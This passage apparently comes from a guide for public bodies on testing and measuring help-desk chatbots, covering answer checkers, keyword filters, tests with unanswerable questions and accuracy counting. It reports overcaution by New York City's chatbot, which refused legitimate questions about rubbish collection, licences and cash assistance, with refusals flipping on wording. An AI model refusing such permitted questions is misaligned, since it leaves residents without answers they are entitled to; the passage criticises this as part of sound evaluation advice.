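If no row or document applies, the chatbot should hand the question to a person, which adds to the staff's work. Suppose the board's chatbot drafts 1,000 answers a month, of which 900 are valid and 100 faulty. At the rates in the Amazon researchers' test, the logic checker would let through two of the faulty answers and 135 of the valid ones, leaving 863 questions for staff. The part-by-part judge would let through 15 faulty answers and 639 valid ones, leaving 346. The better choice depends on how many people answer the board's phones and how much harm a wrong answer does.

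New York's chatbot handled refusals badly. It turned away questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, saying it only covered city government topics, even though these are city government topics. One weekly report listed 48 questions that it should have answered, at least 23 of which it had left unanswered. The auditors asked about business rubbish twice and got a refusal, then a detailed answer. Changing "kid 5 year old" to "5 year old kid" also turned a refusal into an answer. These refusals evidently depended on wording as well as on whether the city had a relevant page. The refusal message that the auditors quote avoided giving a wrong answer, but it didn't name an office the user could contact for the right one.

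Aesthetify chose a narrower fix. Its developer instructed the model to reply neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from answers. This stopped the false titles, but such a filter would also block correct answers about the real specialists the clinic had advertised on its staff, and it would not catch an invented price or opening time.

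Operators can find such gaps before launch by testing the chatbot with questions that their documents don't answer. The housing board could ask for the fee for an appeal that is free, the number of a form that doesn't exist and the deadline for appealing a decision that can't be appealed. It should mix these with questions that the documents do answer, and record how often the chatbot invents a detail and how often it refuses a question it could have answered. The Hamm court thought the clinic should have foreseen questions about its doctors' qualifications, so the test should also include the questions that staff hear most often.

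Organisations need to count carefully when they measure a chatbot's accuracy. New York City's technology office told the City Comptroller's auditors that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by the number of questions gave an accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The office's reports for that month also recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some by asking the same question twice.

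A small test can miss a serious problem. If a chatbot invents nothing when asked 50 unanswerable questions, it could still invent answers to almost 6% of such questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 questions and no inventions, that upper limit falls to about 1%. The board should ask each question in several wordings and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the documents or the rules.
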